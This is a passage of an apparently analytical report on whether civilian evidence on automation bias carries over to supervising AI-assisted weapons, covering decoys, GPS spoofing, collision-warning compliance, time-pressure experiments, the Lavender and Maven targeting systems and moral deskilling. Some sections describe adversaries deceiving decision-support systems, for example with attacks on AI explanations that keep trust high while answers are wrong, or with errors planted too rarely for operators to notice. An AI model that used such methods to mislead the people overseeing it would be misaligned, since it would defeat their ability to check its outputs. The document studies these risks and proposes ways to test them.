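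Six sites are too few to estimate an error rate, and Haun chose ones near major roads, while the Serbs had put many of their decoys elsewhere. His remark that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days may matter more, because the enemy may have changed its methods by the time an officer has seen enough sound recommendations to trust the software.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have used decoys heavily. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The claim comes from the side that built the copies. It also omits how many Russian observers saw a copy and passed it over, so it doesn't show how often the decoys worked.

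More recently, Russia has sent cheap drones, many without warheads, alongside its attack drones. An air-defence system is right to label one of the cheap drones hostile, but the crew may still waste a missile on it. An accuracy score for labels would not reflect this kind of deception.

### Airliners that receive false positions

Civil aviation now also faces deliberate deception. In *GPS spoofing*, someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals, and an aircraft's receiver calculates a false position from them. The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) reports that this happened to Dutch pilots 983 times in the first ten months of 2024, about three times a day. Such attacks rose by some 400% worldwide over the same months, according to OpsGroup, an advisory body for airlines and aviation specialists.

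Opinions differ on how dangerous spoofing has been. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) quotes the group's concern about the ground-proximity warning, which alerts a crew that is about to fly into terrain. After spoofing, the warning doesn't work properly even once the true signal has returned, and it produces so many false alerts that the group saw an "increasing normalization of risk". About 70% of the nearly 2,000 crew members who answered the group's survey rated their concern as very high or extreme, though worried crews were probably more likely to answer. The head of Europe's aviation safety agency told The Wall Street Journal (2024) that spoofing had disrupted operations but had not endangered flights. Both views can be right, because learning to ignore the warning harms a crew only when an alert is real.

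None of these figures shows how often crews believed a false position. The nearest evidence is *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, a simulator study by Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025). Thirty student pilots flew three short trips in a simulated Cessna while the researchers falsified some of the displays. The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, and all of them seemed to assume at first that an instrument or radio had failed. They had a hint, because they had just filled in a questionnaire about the risks of GPS and their trust in it.

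Their mistake was not as bad as it looks, because in two of the three trips the researchers falsified the airspeed, which an aircraft measures from air pressure, not satellites. A pilot who sees a wrong airspeed has good reason to suspect the instrument.

The most experienced students responded in 42 seconds on average and the beginners in 52. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but the test seems to be a mistake. Their F value of 221.90 is exactly the result of comparing the group numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, which shows only that the times are larger than the group numbers. Experienced students also had fewer failures and dangerous moments, which is better evidence that experience helped, although the analysis counted each pilot's three flights together. Students at every level showed equally common signs of confirmation bias, meaning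 that they looked for evidence for their first guess. A single observer judged those signs, and Durieux and colleagues treat them as provisional.

The researchers left out alarms and air traffic control on purpose. Airline crews have both, as well as navigation equipment that doesn't use satellites, so they should do better than these students. A weapon supervisor who sees everything through the deceived system may be closer to the students' position than an airline crew is.

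Spoofing makes cockpit evidence more relevant to weapon supervisors, because it lets researchers study civilian pilots who receive false data from a person. But much of it occurs near wars, where armies use it against drones and missiles, and many of the airliners affected are probably not the intended targets. An enemy facing an air-defence crew has a reason to study how the crew detects false signals and then improve them, but someone spoofing a drone has no such reason to study airline pilots.

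### Making the crew give up on the system

An enemy can also gain by making the crew distrust a system that works. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 30 pilots qualified on Airbus airliners flew a simulator in which an attacker set off false ground-proximity warnings during the landing. Twenty of them broke off the first approach, as their training requires. On the second approach, only one of the 20 broke off again, while 11 switched the warning off. None of the 12 pilots who switched it off at some point would have trusted it later in the flight.

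These pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks, though not what kind or when. Most still obeyed the first alarm, which was the safe thing to do. One false alarm then changed their behaviour far more than this general warning had. The scenario included no real danger from terrain, so it can't show how many would have ignored a true alarm, which is the number an air-defence crew would most need.

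*Position* (2025), which draws on research into how people use AI, argues that such attacks are self-limiting. People trust an aid mainly for its performance, so frequent or severe errors soon make them stop using it, and the attacker can no longer influence them through it. This is somewhat reassuring for a hospital, but an enemy with missiles may want a crew to abandon its warning system, because the crew is then easier to hit.

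A patient enemy could instead deceive the system so rarely that nobody stops trusting it. The experiments on reliance suggest this would work, because people check a machine least when it is nearly always right. An enemy can also save its best deception for when it matters most, which the experimenters who planted wrong advice were not trying to do.

Screens that give reasons for a recommendation may not help much against deception. *When AI Persuades* (2026) examines attacks on the explanation that accompanies an AI's answer, in which a plausible explanation keeps users' trust high even though the answer is wrong. An enemy would have to get inside the software to do this to a weapon supervisor, which is much harder than building a wooden decoy tank. Still, the possibility is a reason not to treat the system's explanation as a second source of evidence.

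### Whether soldiers' suspicion protects them

People who expect soldiers to do better than pilots can fairly reply that soldiers know someone is trying to fool them, whereas most airline pilots have spent their careers without that worry. Haun did not simply trust the radar about the convoy of refugees. The West Point cadets were also more sceptical than the public in the survey by Kahn and colleagues. Among the public, those who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points.

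However, nobody had designed the wrong advice in that survey to fool a wary cadet. Someone can also expect deception without recognising it. The pilots over Kosovo expected decoys and bombed them anyway.

Deception can also make a soldier suspect civilians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one vehicle in ten on a road is military, and that 2% of the military vehicles look civilian. Then about one civilian-looking car in 450 is military. If the enemy starts using ordinary cars for half of its traffic, that rises to one in 19. A soldier who learns of this is right to be more suspicious, because the risk has grown more than twentyfold. But if he treats every civilian-looking car as hostile, he will be wrong 18 times out of 19.

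Whether a warning helps therefore depends on what it contains. Skitka's lesson on automation bias helped her students resist wrong instructions, but no enemy had devised those instructions. Nobody seems to have tested weapon supervisors by giving some a general warning and others a description of the actual trick. Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect that the general warning would mostly change how readily supervisors reject the system's advice, rather than how well they detect deception.

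Average accuracy figures from civil settings are nearly worthless for weapons, because the enemy decides the mix of cases. Opponents of borrowing civil evidence conclude that all civil accuracy figures are worthless for weapons, but a separate figure for each kind of case can still be useful, at least until the enemy finds a new kind. The reasons people make mistakes may carry over better than any rate, and an enemy who knows those reasons can exploit them. The defenders have shown that soldiers are suspicious, meaning that they are quicker to judge something a fake, but have yet to show that soldiers are better than pilots at telling a fake from the real thing.

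### An exercise with an opposing team

Armies already hold exercises in which one unit plays the enemy, and these could test how deception affects the system and its supervisor. The organisers know what every vehicle really is, so they can mark each decision right or wrong, which is rarely possible in war.

Crews would first supervise the system through a long run of mostly easy cases, to build their trust in it. For half of the crews, an opposing team would then set up the cases with real vehicles, decoys and civilian cars, using any tactics that worked. The other half would meet the same number of system errors, scattered at random. If crews missed the errors the opposing team caused much more often than the random ones, the miss rates from experiments with random errors would be too low for weapons. If trained crews caught both equally well, that would support applying those rates to weapons.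 Airline pilots could do the same task for comparison, after enough practice to make it fair.

The organisers would have to record how many real targets each crew refused as well as how many fakes it accepted, or they couldn't tell better judgement from more suspicion. By a standard calculation, they would need about 93 fakes in each group to distinguish a crew that catches 70% of them from one that catches 50%, and more if the same few people make all the decisions. The exercise should run for several days so that the opposing team can change its methods.

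An opposing team from the same army will share some of that army's blind spots, so crews that do well against it may still lose to a real enemy. Evidence from an actual war would help, but it disappears quickly. NATO's survey team started work in Kosovo in early July 1999, about two weeks after the deadline for the Serbian withdrawal. By then the Serbs had been able to remove what they could salvage. Haun recommends that assessment teams enter with the ground forces.

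## Time pressure and the number of targets

A soldier in an air-defence post may have ten seconds to judge an incoming object. An officer with a list of 80 proposed targets may have a whole working day, or six minutes for each. People call both limits time pressure, but only the first comes from the enemy. The object's speed and distance set the soldier's limit, and nobody on his side can extend it. The officer's limit depends on how many targets his headquarters wants and how many people it assigns to review them, so his commanders could double the time for each target by adding a second officer.

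The soldier's closest civilian counterpart is a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, and the officer's is a clinician with a long queue of cases.

### Pilots with seconds to act

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft. If one comes dangerously close, TCAS instructs the pilot to climb or descend, and it is designed for a pilot who starts to respond about five seconds later. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022), from EUROCONTROL, the body that coordinates European air traffic, describes the system as a last-resort safety net that works fully only if pilots respond promptly and accurately.

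Airlines train pilots to obey the collision-avoidance system TCAS at once, even against a controller's instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb while a controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft obeyed a TCAS command to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Crews handle an engine failure on the runway in a similar way. Before each take-off they work out a decision speed. If an engine fails below that speed, the captain can still brake to a stop, but above it too little runway remains, so they take off and deal with the engine in the air. Deciding this in advance means they don't have to weigh the options at 150 miles an hour.

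Pilots obey TCAS less often than this training suggests. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked pilots' responses against radar recordings for EUROCONTROL. FlightGlobal reports that eight seconds after the first command, pilots were following it correctly in only 38% of cases, had not followed it in nearly 24%, and were flying in the opposite direction in 33%. Pilots followed some commands more often when the commands lasted 12 seconds or longer, so part of the problem is that pilots respond slowly. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the data can't show directly whether safety suffered.

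Pilots report following commands more often. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, they reported not following 15% of commands and responding in the opposite direction to 6%. The gap may come from different definitions or airspace, but it is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how they use their equipment. The most common reason for not following a command was that the crew had seen the other aircraft. American rules allow crews not to follow a command in that case, according to NBAA (2012), the US business aviation association, while the international standard is to obey unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

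Time pressure does not always make people obey a machine, even one they have trained to obey. A pilot may trust what she sees through the window instead, but an air-defence crew usually has no window, which is one reason to expect it to obey more often.

### What a wrong command costs

Obeying at once is sensible if the machine is right often enough for the stakes. Let $p$ be the chance that a command is right, $C_{\text{obey}}$ the cost of obeying a wrong command, and $C_{\text{ignore}}$ the cost of ignoring a right one. Obeying is the better choice if

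$$p > \frac{C_{\text{obey}}}{C_{\text{obey}} + C_{\text{ignore}}}$$

A pilot who obeys a wrong collision warning usually climbs a few hundred feet needlessly, while ignoring a correct one can kill everyone on two aircraft. If ignoring a correct warning is 1,000 times as bad as obeying a wrong one, pilots should obey even if only one warning in 900 is correct.

Suppose that an air-defence system labels an object as a missile heading for a post with 20 soldiers. If the object might instead be an airliner carrying 200 people, a crew that counts every life equally should fire only if the label is more than 91% likely to be right. If the only alternative is a friendly jet with two people in it, the threshold is 9%. In the earlier invented example based on Iraq in 2003, about 69% of the alarms were real, so the crew should have fired if the other possibility was a friendly jet, but not if it was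 an airliner.

A pilot knows before takeoff that an unnecessary climb does little harm, but a weapon crew can't know in advance how much harm a wrong shot will do, because that depends on who is in the aircraft. Holding fire isn't a safe default, since an apparent missile may be real. The crew of the USS Vincennes faced this choice with Iran Air 655, under a rule that treated unidentified aircraft as hostile.

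Some weapons resemble the cockpit case. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each attack. As long as crewed aircraft are kept out of that part of the sky, a wrong shot wastes an interceptor and perhaps destroys a friendly drone, while a missed drone may hit a block of flats. Letting the machine fire at once can then be right for the same reason that obeying TCAS is.

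### Decision aids against the clock

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked volunteers to find letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made unaided people worse at telling whether a letter was there, but it did not have this effect on people with the aid. People searched the image less when they were short of time, and less when they had the aid. Aided performance held up because the aid was good, even though people were checking less. With or without time pressure, people with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

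In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended more on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

When the AI's recommendation appears also matters. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 online participants logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Some saw an AI's recommendation before they answered, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. Half of the participants worked with timers on the screen.

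| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown before their own answer | 41% | 59% |
| Followed wrong advice shown after their own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Correct answers with advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Correct answers with no AI | 66% | 51% |

Time pressure clearly increased reliance on bad advice when the advice came first, but people who saw the advice first still did far better than people who had none. An air-defence crew in automatic mode sees the machine's label first. An officer could judge the picture before he sees the recommendation, as the West Point cadets did, though in this experiment that order added about 14 seconds per puzzle when time was short.

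In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who had worked with timers kept much the same habits after the timers were gone. If soldiers do the same, a crew that learned to decide quickly during a bombardment may go on doing so when it has time to check.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* that other experiments disagree about the effect of time pressure because people may need time to move away from whichever judgement came first. In one experiment the AI's prediction came first, and people with more time were better at correcting it. In another, people answered first, and those with more time were more likely to accept the AI's advice. Pressure therefore increased reliance on the AI in the first experiment and reduced it in the second.

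Their own experiment tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 simulated emergencies, all with limited time. Clinicians were more likely to make the right decision when the AI summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Because there were no untimed cases for comparison, the experiment can't show the effect of time pressure.

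Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested a task closer to the officer's. They showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. The participants answered, saw the answer of a system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they saw for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those they saw for 10 seconds.

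The paper's title presents this as increased reliance, but much of it has a simpler cause. People who had only 2 seconds made more mistakes in their initial judgments, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. People's willingness to give way hardly changed. A calculation from the published averages shows that people gave way in about half of their disagreements with the system after 2 seconds, and in slightly under half after 10.

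Hua and colleagues also did not find that time pressure made people significantly more likely to accept the system's errors. They point out that the system made only two errors at each speed, too few to rule out such an effect. Once people saw the system's verdict, their accuracy on the pairs it got wrong fell by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look.

Professionals show a similar pattern. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They judged half of the images under a 10-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Staff abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 19 times in 280 both with and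 without the countdown. Those mistakes were 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition the difference could easily be chance. More experienced staff relied on the AI less.

Two studies used tasks closer to military work. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people accept or reject an aid's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People made poorer use of the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped under both time limits but didn't remove the harm from the shorter one. An older study of missile strike planning, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that planners used the automation more often when time was short but did not significantly change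 how they solved the problem.

Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on automation. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that time pressure did not increase people's reliance on an aid that was right 85% of the time. People did the task more accurately without the aid, so they had little reason to rely on it.

The experiments suggest that people check less under time pressure and rely more on the machine when its answer comes first. They don't establish how often this would happen in weapon crews, because no participant was in danger and most were volunteers without special training.

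### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The reports about Lavender, the Israeli army's software, concern pressure from the number of targets. Abraham's article in +972 Magazine reported that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. An intelligence officer told Abraham he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day, mainly checking that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate from the army's own sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were there by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

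The army denied this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports, writing in a footnote that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin and attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The footnote doesn't set out the evidence. The claim it disputes also differs slightly from what Abraham's source said. He described how long he spent on a target, and an officer can spend 20 seconds even if no one limits him to that.

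He probably wasn't short of time. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so unless other work filled his day, he could have spent much longer on each. The main problem in his account is the check itself. Looking for a man's voice or face would catch a phone that had passed from a fighter to his wife, but not one that had passed to his brother. Giving the officer an hour would change little if his task stayed the same.

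The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer isn't reassuring either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software scores each person and lists the 5,000 who score above a threshold, 95% of whom are fighters. If commanders lower the threshold, the list grows to 20,000 people, of whom 85% are fighters. The number of people listed by mistake rises from 250 to 3,000. An officer who reviews the longer list in the same number of hours has a quarter of the time for each name, and each name is three times as likely to be wrong.

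Both accounts could be partly true, since commanders can set a low standard and officers can check quickly. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long officers spent on each case and how many they refused.

### A thousand targets in a day

The pace of American strikes on Iran is less disputed. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven made it possible for US forces to hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Central Command used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also cite an earlier comparison in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

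A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this isn't how long anybody spent on a target. Many people can review targets at once, and planners usually choose fixed targets well before a war starts. If each target needed half an hour of review, 42 officers working 12-hour shifts could review all thousand in a day. Public reporting doesn't establish how many people reviewed these targets, how long they took, how many targets they rejected, or how many Maven had proposed.

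The number of reviewers therefore matters more than the number of strikes. If Central Command's former team of ten for preventing civilian harm had to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, it could spend about seven minutes on each. The one person left on the team would have 43 seconds. The strike on the school in Minab was one of that day's attacks, and finding and comparing the satellite images that showed the mistake would have taken longer than 43 seconds.

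The reduction from 2,000 people to 20 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Software can take over the clerks' work of copying coordinates between systems without any loss of human judgement. But if some of the 2,000 also noticed when a building had changed, the army needs to know who does that now.

Clinicians also work quickly through long lists. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually estimate tumour cells by eye because counting them takes too long, and that time pressure in clinics comes from the number of cases. Their experiment used a countdown instead, so it doesn't measure the kind of pressure that an officer with a long list of targets faces. According to research that Hua and colleagues cite, passport officers are expected to process each passenger in 40 to 70 seconds.

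A radiologist who takes a minute over a mammogram is sorting cases, because a woman she recalls has further tests before anyone operates. A passport officer can send a doubtful traveller to a colleague with more time. In Abraham's account, by contrast, the quick look was among the last checks before a bomb. An army could copy the clinical arrangement by using the quick look only to remove doubtful names and having somebody else review the rest slowly. This would reduce the number of strikes unless the army added staff.

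### How short a veto can be

In his guidelines on human control of weapons, Noel Sharkey sorts weapons into five levels by what the human does.

| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies the target and decides before starting the attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that software proposes | Acceptable if there is time to deliberate |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has chosen | Unacceptable |
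| 4 | Has a short time to veto an attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Has no part in choosing or attacking the target | Unacceptable |

Sharkey argues in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that a supervisor with a few seconds to veto an attack will tend to accept what the machine has chosen. He bases this on the psychology of fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking produces an answer at once, suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. Slow thinking can correct it, but needs more time than the supervisor has, as well as attention.

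The argument is strongest when the veto period is too short for the checks it is supposed to allow. Suppose noticing an alert takes a crew 5 seconds, querying the aircraft takes 15 and pressing the button takes 2. A veto period of 10 seconds then lets the crew veto the attack but not find out whether they should. In a mass attack, the crew has both more targets and less time for each. If six objects arrive together, even a one-minute veto period leaves only 10 seconds per object.

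Sharkey's levels are less useful for approval lists, because they don't specify how much time the supervisor has. An officer who spends an hour on one proposed target, with fresh images, is at level 3, which Sharkey considers unacceptable. One who picks 200 names from a list in a morning is at level 2, though Sharkey would object to the hurry. His evidence against level 3 is an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at that level became significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. An army choosing between levels would also need to know how much they gained when it was right.

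The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which he cites as errors caused by the demand for a fast veto, are poor examples. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, and the F/A-18's pilot died because an officer's order to get ready unintentionally launched a missile.

The main reply to Sharkey is that people can exercise control before battle. The Cipher Brief's article argues that accountability can't depend on an operator's final click under fire. It proposes that armies decide where humans belong in each type of mission, keeping individual approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and letting supervised machines handle mass attacks. US policy already allows supervised autonomous weapons for urgent defence of bases and ships.

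Before a take-off, the crew decides what it will do at each speed. But the crew knows the runway's length and the aircraft's weight, and the runway doesn't change during the take-off. Rules for air-defence weapons depend on guesses about what will be in the sky. Patriot's designers decided in advance which flight paths to treat as those of an anti-radiation missile, and a descending Tornado's path matched. A bad rule can also cause the same mistake in every battery that uses it.

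Advance rules are safer when they limit where, when and at what a weapon may fire. A commander could allow automatic fire only over the sea, below a certain height, and during hours when no friendly aircraft are due. The crew would then watch whether those conditions still hold and switch the system back to manual when an aircraft is returning early. They would have minutes to decide, if headquarters tells them about the aircraft. Sharkey's guidelines would still rule this out, because he requires someone to deliberate about each specific attack. His critics accept deliberation about a class of attacks when the alternative is to let some incoming attacks through.

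The reply is much weaker for target lists. Defenders have no time to study an incoming missile, but a building on a list will usually still be there tomorrow. Attackers may want to hit many buildings on the same morning to preserve surprise, which is a reason to finish the reviews beforehand.

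## The moral weight of killing, and whether moral skill decays like flying skill

An officer who had a whole morning for each target would still be deciding whether to kill someone. Some people think this makes supervising weapons different in kind from the civil jobs, so that no adjustment to findings from cockpits or clinics can account for the difference.

In that form, the view is mostly about what matters morally, and no experiment could refute it. But it also leads to claims about behaviour that evidence can support or weaken. One is that people lose the ability to judge when killing is right once machines do most of the judging. Another is that the thought of killing changes how much people rely on a machine.

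### Vallor's argument

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has made the best-known case that automated war erodes moral judgement. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she starts from Aristotle's idea that people acquire virtues through practice. They become honest by telling the truth, at first by copying someone honest, until they can judge for themselves whom to tell, when and how much. Aristotle called this judgement *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Skill alone isn't virtue, because someone may know how to act well but not bother, or do it only for a reward. But Vallor argues that without the skill, even a well-meaning person will fail to act well.

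Soldiers practise this judgement when they decide whom to shoot and with how much force. A supervisor who only approves or vetoes a machine's choices uses a much narrower set of skills, may have only seconds to decide, and may be watching dozens of machines. Vallor also points out that to overrule a decision well, a person needs experience of making such decisions and learning from the results. If machines make all these decisions, supervisors cannot get that experience.

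She calls the result *moral deskilling* and thinks it would be a loss even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. People regret losing a handicraft even when factory goods are just as good, and she thinks moral skill is worth far more than handicraft. She also argues that ideals such as honour and compassion separate soldiers from mercenaries, restrain them in battle, and make it easier for societies to live together afterwards.

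Vallor accepts that soldiers in a firefight have little time for moral reflection, but argues that keeping a military operation from descending into chaos takes a great deal of moral skill, and that rules of engagement don't help if nobody can apply them well. She also grants that armies can do the same damage without computers, by replacing judgement with checklists and decision trees.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Shannon Vallor argues that automation can erode moral skills, but that technology could also help people develop them. She thinks market and cultural forces don't currently favour this second outcome.

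Evidence from aviation bears on only part of Vallor's argument. A captain who led patrols for ten years and then moved to a console might lose judgement he once had, as Casner's airline pilots seem to have lost some of their navigation skill. But much of Vallor's worry concerns people like a lieutenant who starts at the console and may never acquire that judgement. A study of pilots who all learned to fly by hand provides no evidence about them.

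Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with her focus on individuals. He thinks new technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right character. The cuts to Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm illustrate the difference. Every officer at the headquarters may be as conscientious as before, but the headquarters is now worse at finding out that a building is a school. Rehiring the team would fix that, but giving officers more moral practice wouldn't.

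### Whether virtue fades like navigation

Navigation skills faded in Casner's pilots, but concluding that moral judgement would also fade in weapon supervisors assumes that virtue, like a skill, fades without practice.

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas argues that acquiring a virtue is like learning to play the piano, because the learner needs a teacher and has to want to understand and improve. She distinguishes skill from routine, such as driving the same way to work every day, which someone may do without thinking and never get better at. By this test, an officer who repeatedly approves software recommendations may not be practicing moral judgment at all.

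Annas also expects a skilled person to be able to explain what she does. Matt Stichter, another philosopher who treats virtue as a skill, disagrees, citing psychological research in which experts often act well without being able to say how. If Annas is right, an army could look for decay by listening to officers' reasons, and worry when someone who used to mention the washing on the line starts to mention only the software's score. If Stichter is right, reasons are a poor guide, and an officer might keep giving good ones long after he stopped acting on them. Similarly, the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine could still write down the correct rule afterwards.

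Aristotle thought the resemblance between virtue and skill was limited. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people can forget what they have learned but can't forget practical wisdom. He also says that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who makes it by accident, but that the reverse is true of virtue. A pilot who deliberately flies too low to demonstrate an alarm has lost no skill, but an officer who knowingly approves a strike on a family has shown that he lacks a virtue.

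Vallor can answer that she only says virtue *depends* on skills, and that the skills need practice. This makes her prediction narrower. An officer could care as much as ever about civilians while getting worse at noticing them.

To show that moral skill decays, researchers would have to test the same people before and after they stopped practising, or compare them with people who kept practising. They would also need a way to score the answers. Casner could compare a pilot's altitude with the one the controller had assigned. Parts of moral judgement can be scored in a similar way. Raters can check whether an officer noticed the playground, asked who else lived in the building, or remembered that the law gives hospitals special protection. But there is no agreed answer to whether 12 expected civilian deaths are too many to accept for killing one enemy commander. Military lawyers could rule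 out extreme answers, but careful lawyers would still disagree about many of the others.

A simulator needs an answer key to score trainees, and the consensus of experienced officers is no better a key here than it was for the Patriot trainer. Vallor doubts that simulations have enough "situational richness and moral gravity" to produce virtue. Scoring is also a problem because virtue includes doing the right thing for its own sake, and trainees who know they are being scored have another reason to do it.

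Nobody seems to have measured whether weapon supervisors lose moral skill. An army could test one part that can be scored, which is how much an officer notices in a case. It could randomly assign some new officers to approve software recommendations and others to build up targets from raw intelligence. Two years later, both groups would judge the same cases without software, and raters who didn't know which group each officer was in would count what each had noticed. If the approvers noticed less, that would be the first direct support for Vallor's worry.

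### Not looking, and looking but giving way

Suppose an officer reviewing the school in Minab could have opened recent satellite images with one click. If he never opened them, he would have shown *weak automation bias*, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes as following a machine without looking at accessible evidence against it. If he opened them, saw the football pitch and approved the strike anyway because the software was usually right, he would have shown *strong automation bias*.

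Evidence counts as accessible only if someone in that job could reasonably have found and understood it. A crew with ten seconds and a single radar display may therefore show neither kind of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues list the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as examples of automation bias, though the Tornado case fits their definition poorly. They apply the definition more strictly to Lavender, arguing that if the officers had no time to verify its targets, the wrongful deaths came from misuse of the system rather than automation bias. That moves the blame from the officers to whoever set the pace.

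They regard weak bias as negligence. Strong bias is harder to establish, because someone who defers may simply doubt himself, and deferring to a better judge is often sensible. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology staff replaced their own estimates with the AI's in 67 cases. In 38 of these they went from right to wrong, and in 29 they improved.

Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found clearer evidence in a game about trust, in which players formed their own view of whether a partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advised to by a message labelled as an AI's. Advice labelled as an expert's made no significant difference.

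Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive if it goes beyond what the system's accuracy warrants, regardless of the person's self-confidence. But a weapon supervisor who hears about few of his errors doesn't know that accuracy, so he can look biased to anyone with the full record even though his trust fits everything he knows.

They think strong bias threatens agency because the biased person acts against their own judgement. In their example, a radiologist believes a lump in the lung is suspicious but discharges the patient because the system calls it benign. They concede that the argument is weaker if the radiologist is unsure, and in such cases they look for a pattern instead. People who see a system fail repeatedly and trust it as much as before are no longer adjusting their beliefs to the evidence. Organisations can encourage this. If staff have to write a justification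 whenever they depart from the software but not when they follow it, they may stop thinking of themselves as entitled to decide.

People also want a human in the loop so that someone weighs the reasons for and against killing this particular person. An officer who says "there was evidence against it, but the system is usually right" has given a reason to trust the system but not a reason to kill the person. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that a wrongful death caused by such deference is morally more troubling than one caused by a weapon that somebody had openly authorised to decide.

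This conclusion seems too strong. An officer who gives way only some of the time still prevents some wrongful deaths that a fully autonomous weapon would cause. The argument works better against armies than against officers, because an army that presents an officer's signature as proof of human judgement is claiming a safeguard that may not exist.

### Experiments in which people pretend to kill

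According to *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines*, most research on moral dilemmas and autonomous systems has focused on which values to build into the machine, rather than on how the machine affects its user's decisions. Researchers have since studied that effect in several experiments.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had volunteers play drone operators after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had said that it could make mistakes, then agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer could change the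 answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Volunteers never found out who was right.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people, laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

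These rates are far above the 8.3% at which West Point cadets adopted wrong advice on cases they could check. Part of the gap comes from counting, because the volunteers' reversals include the ones that corrected a mistake. If $a$ is the share of answers that were right at first, $r_c$ the share of right answers that people abandoned and $r_w$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$\text{correct after disagreement} = a(1-r_c) + (1-a)\,r_w$$

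In the first experiment, this and the overall reversal rate imply that people abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some idea of when they were wrong. The second experiment's figures are less consistent. They imply that people abandoned 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to abandon right answers.

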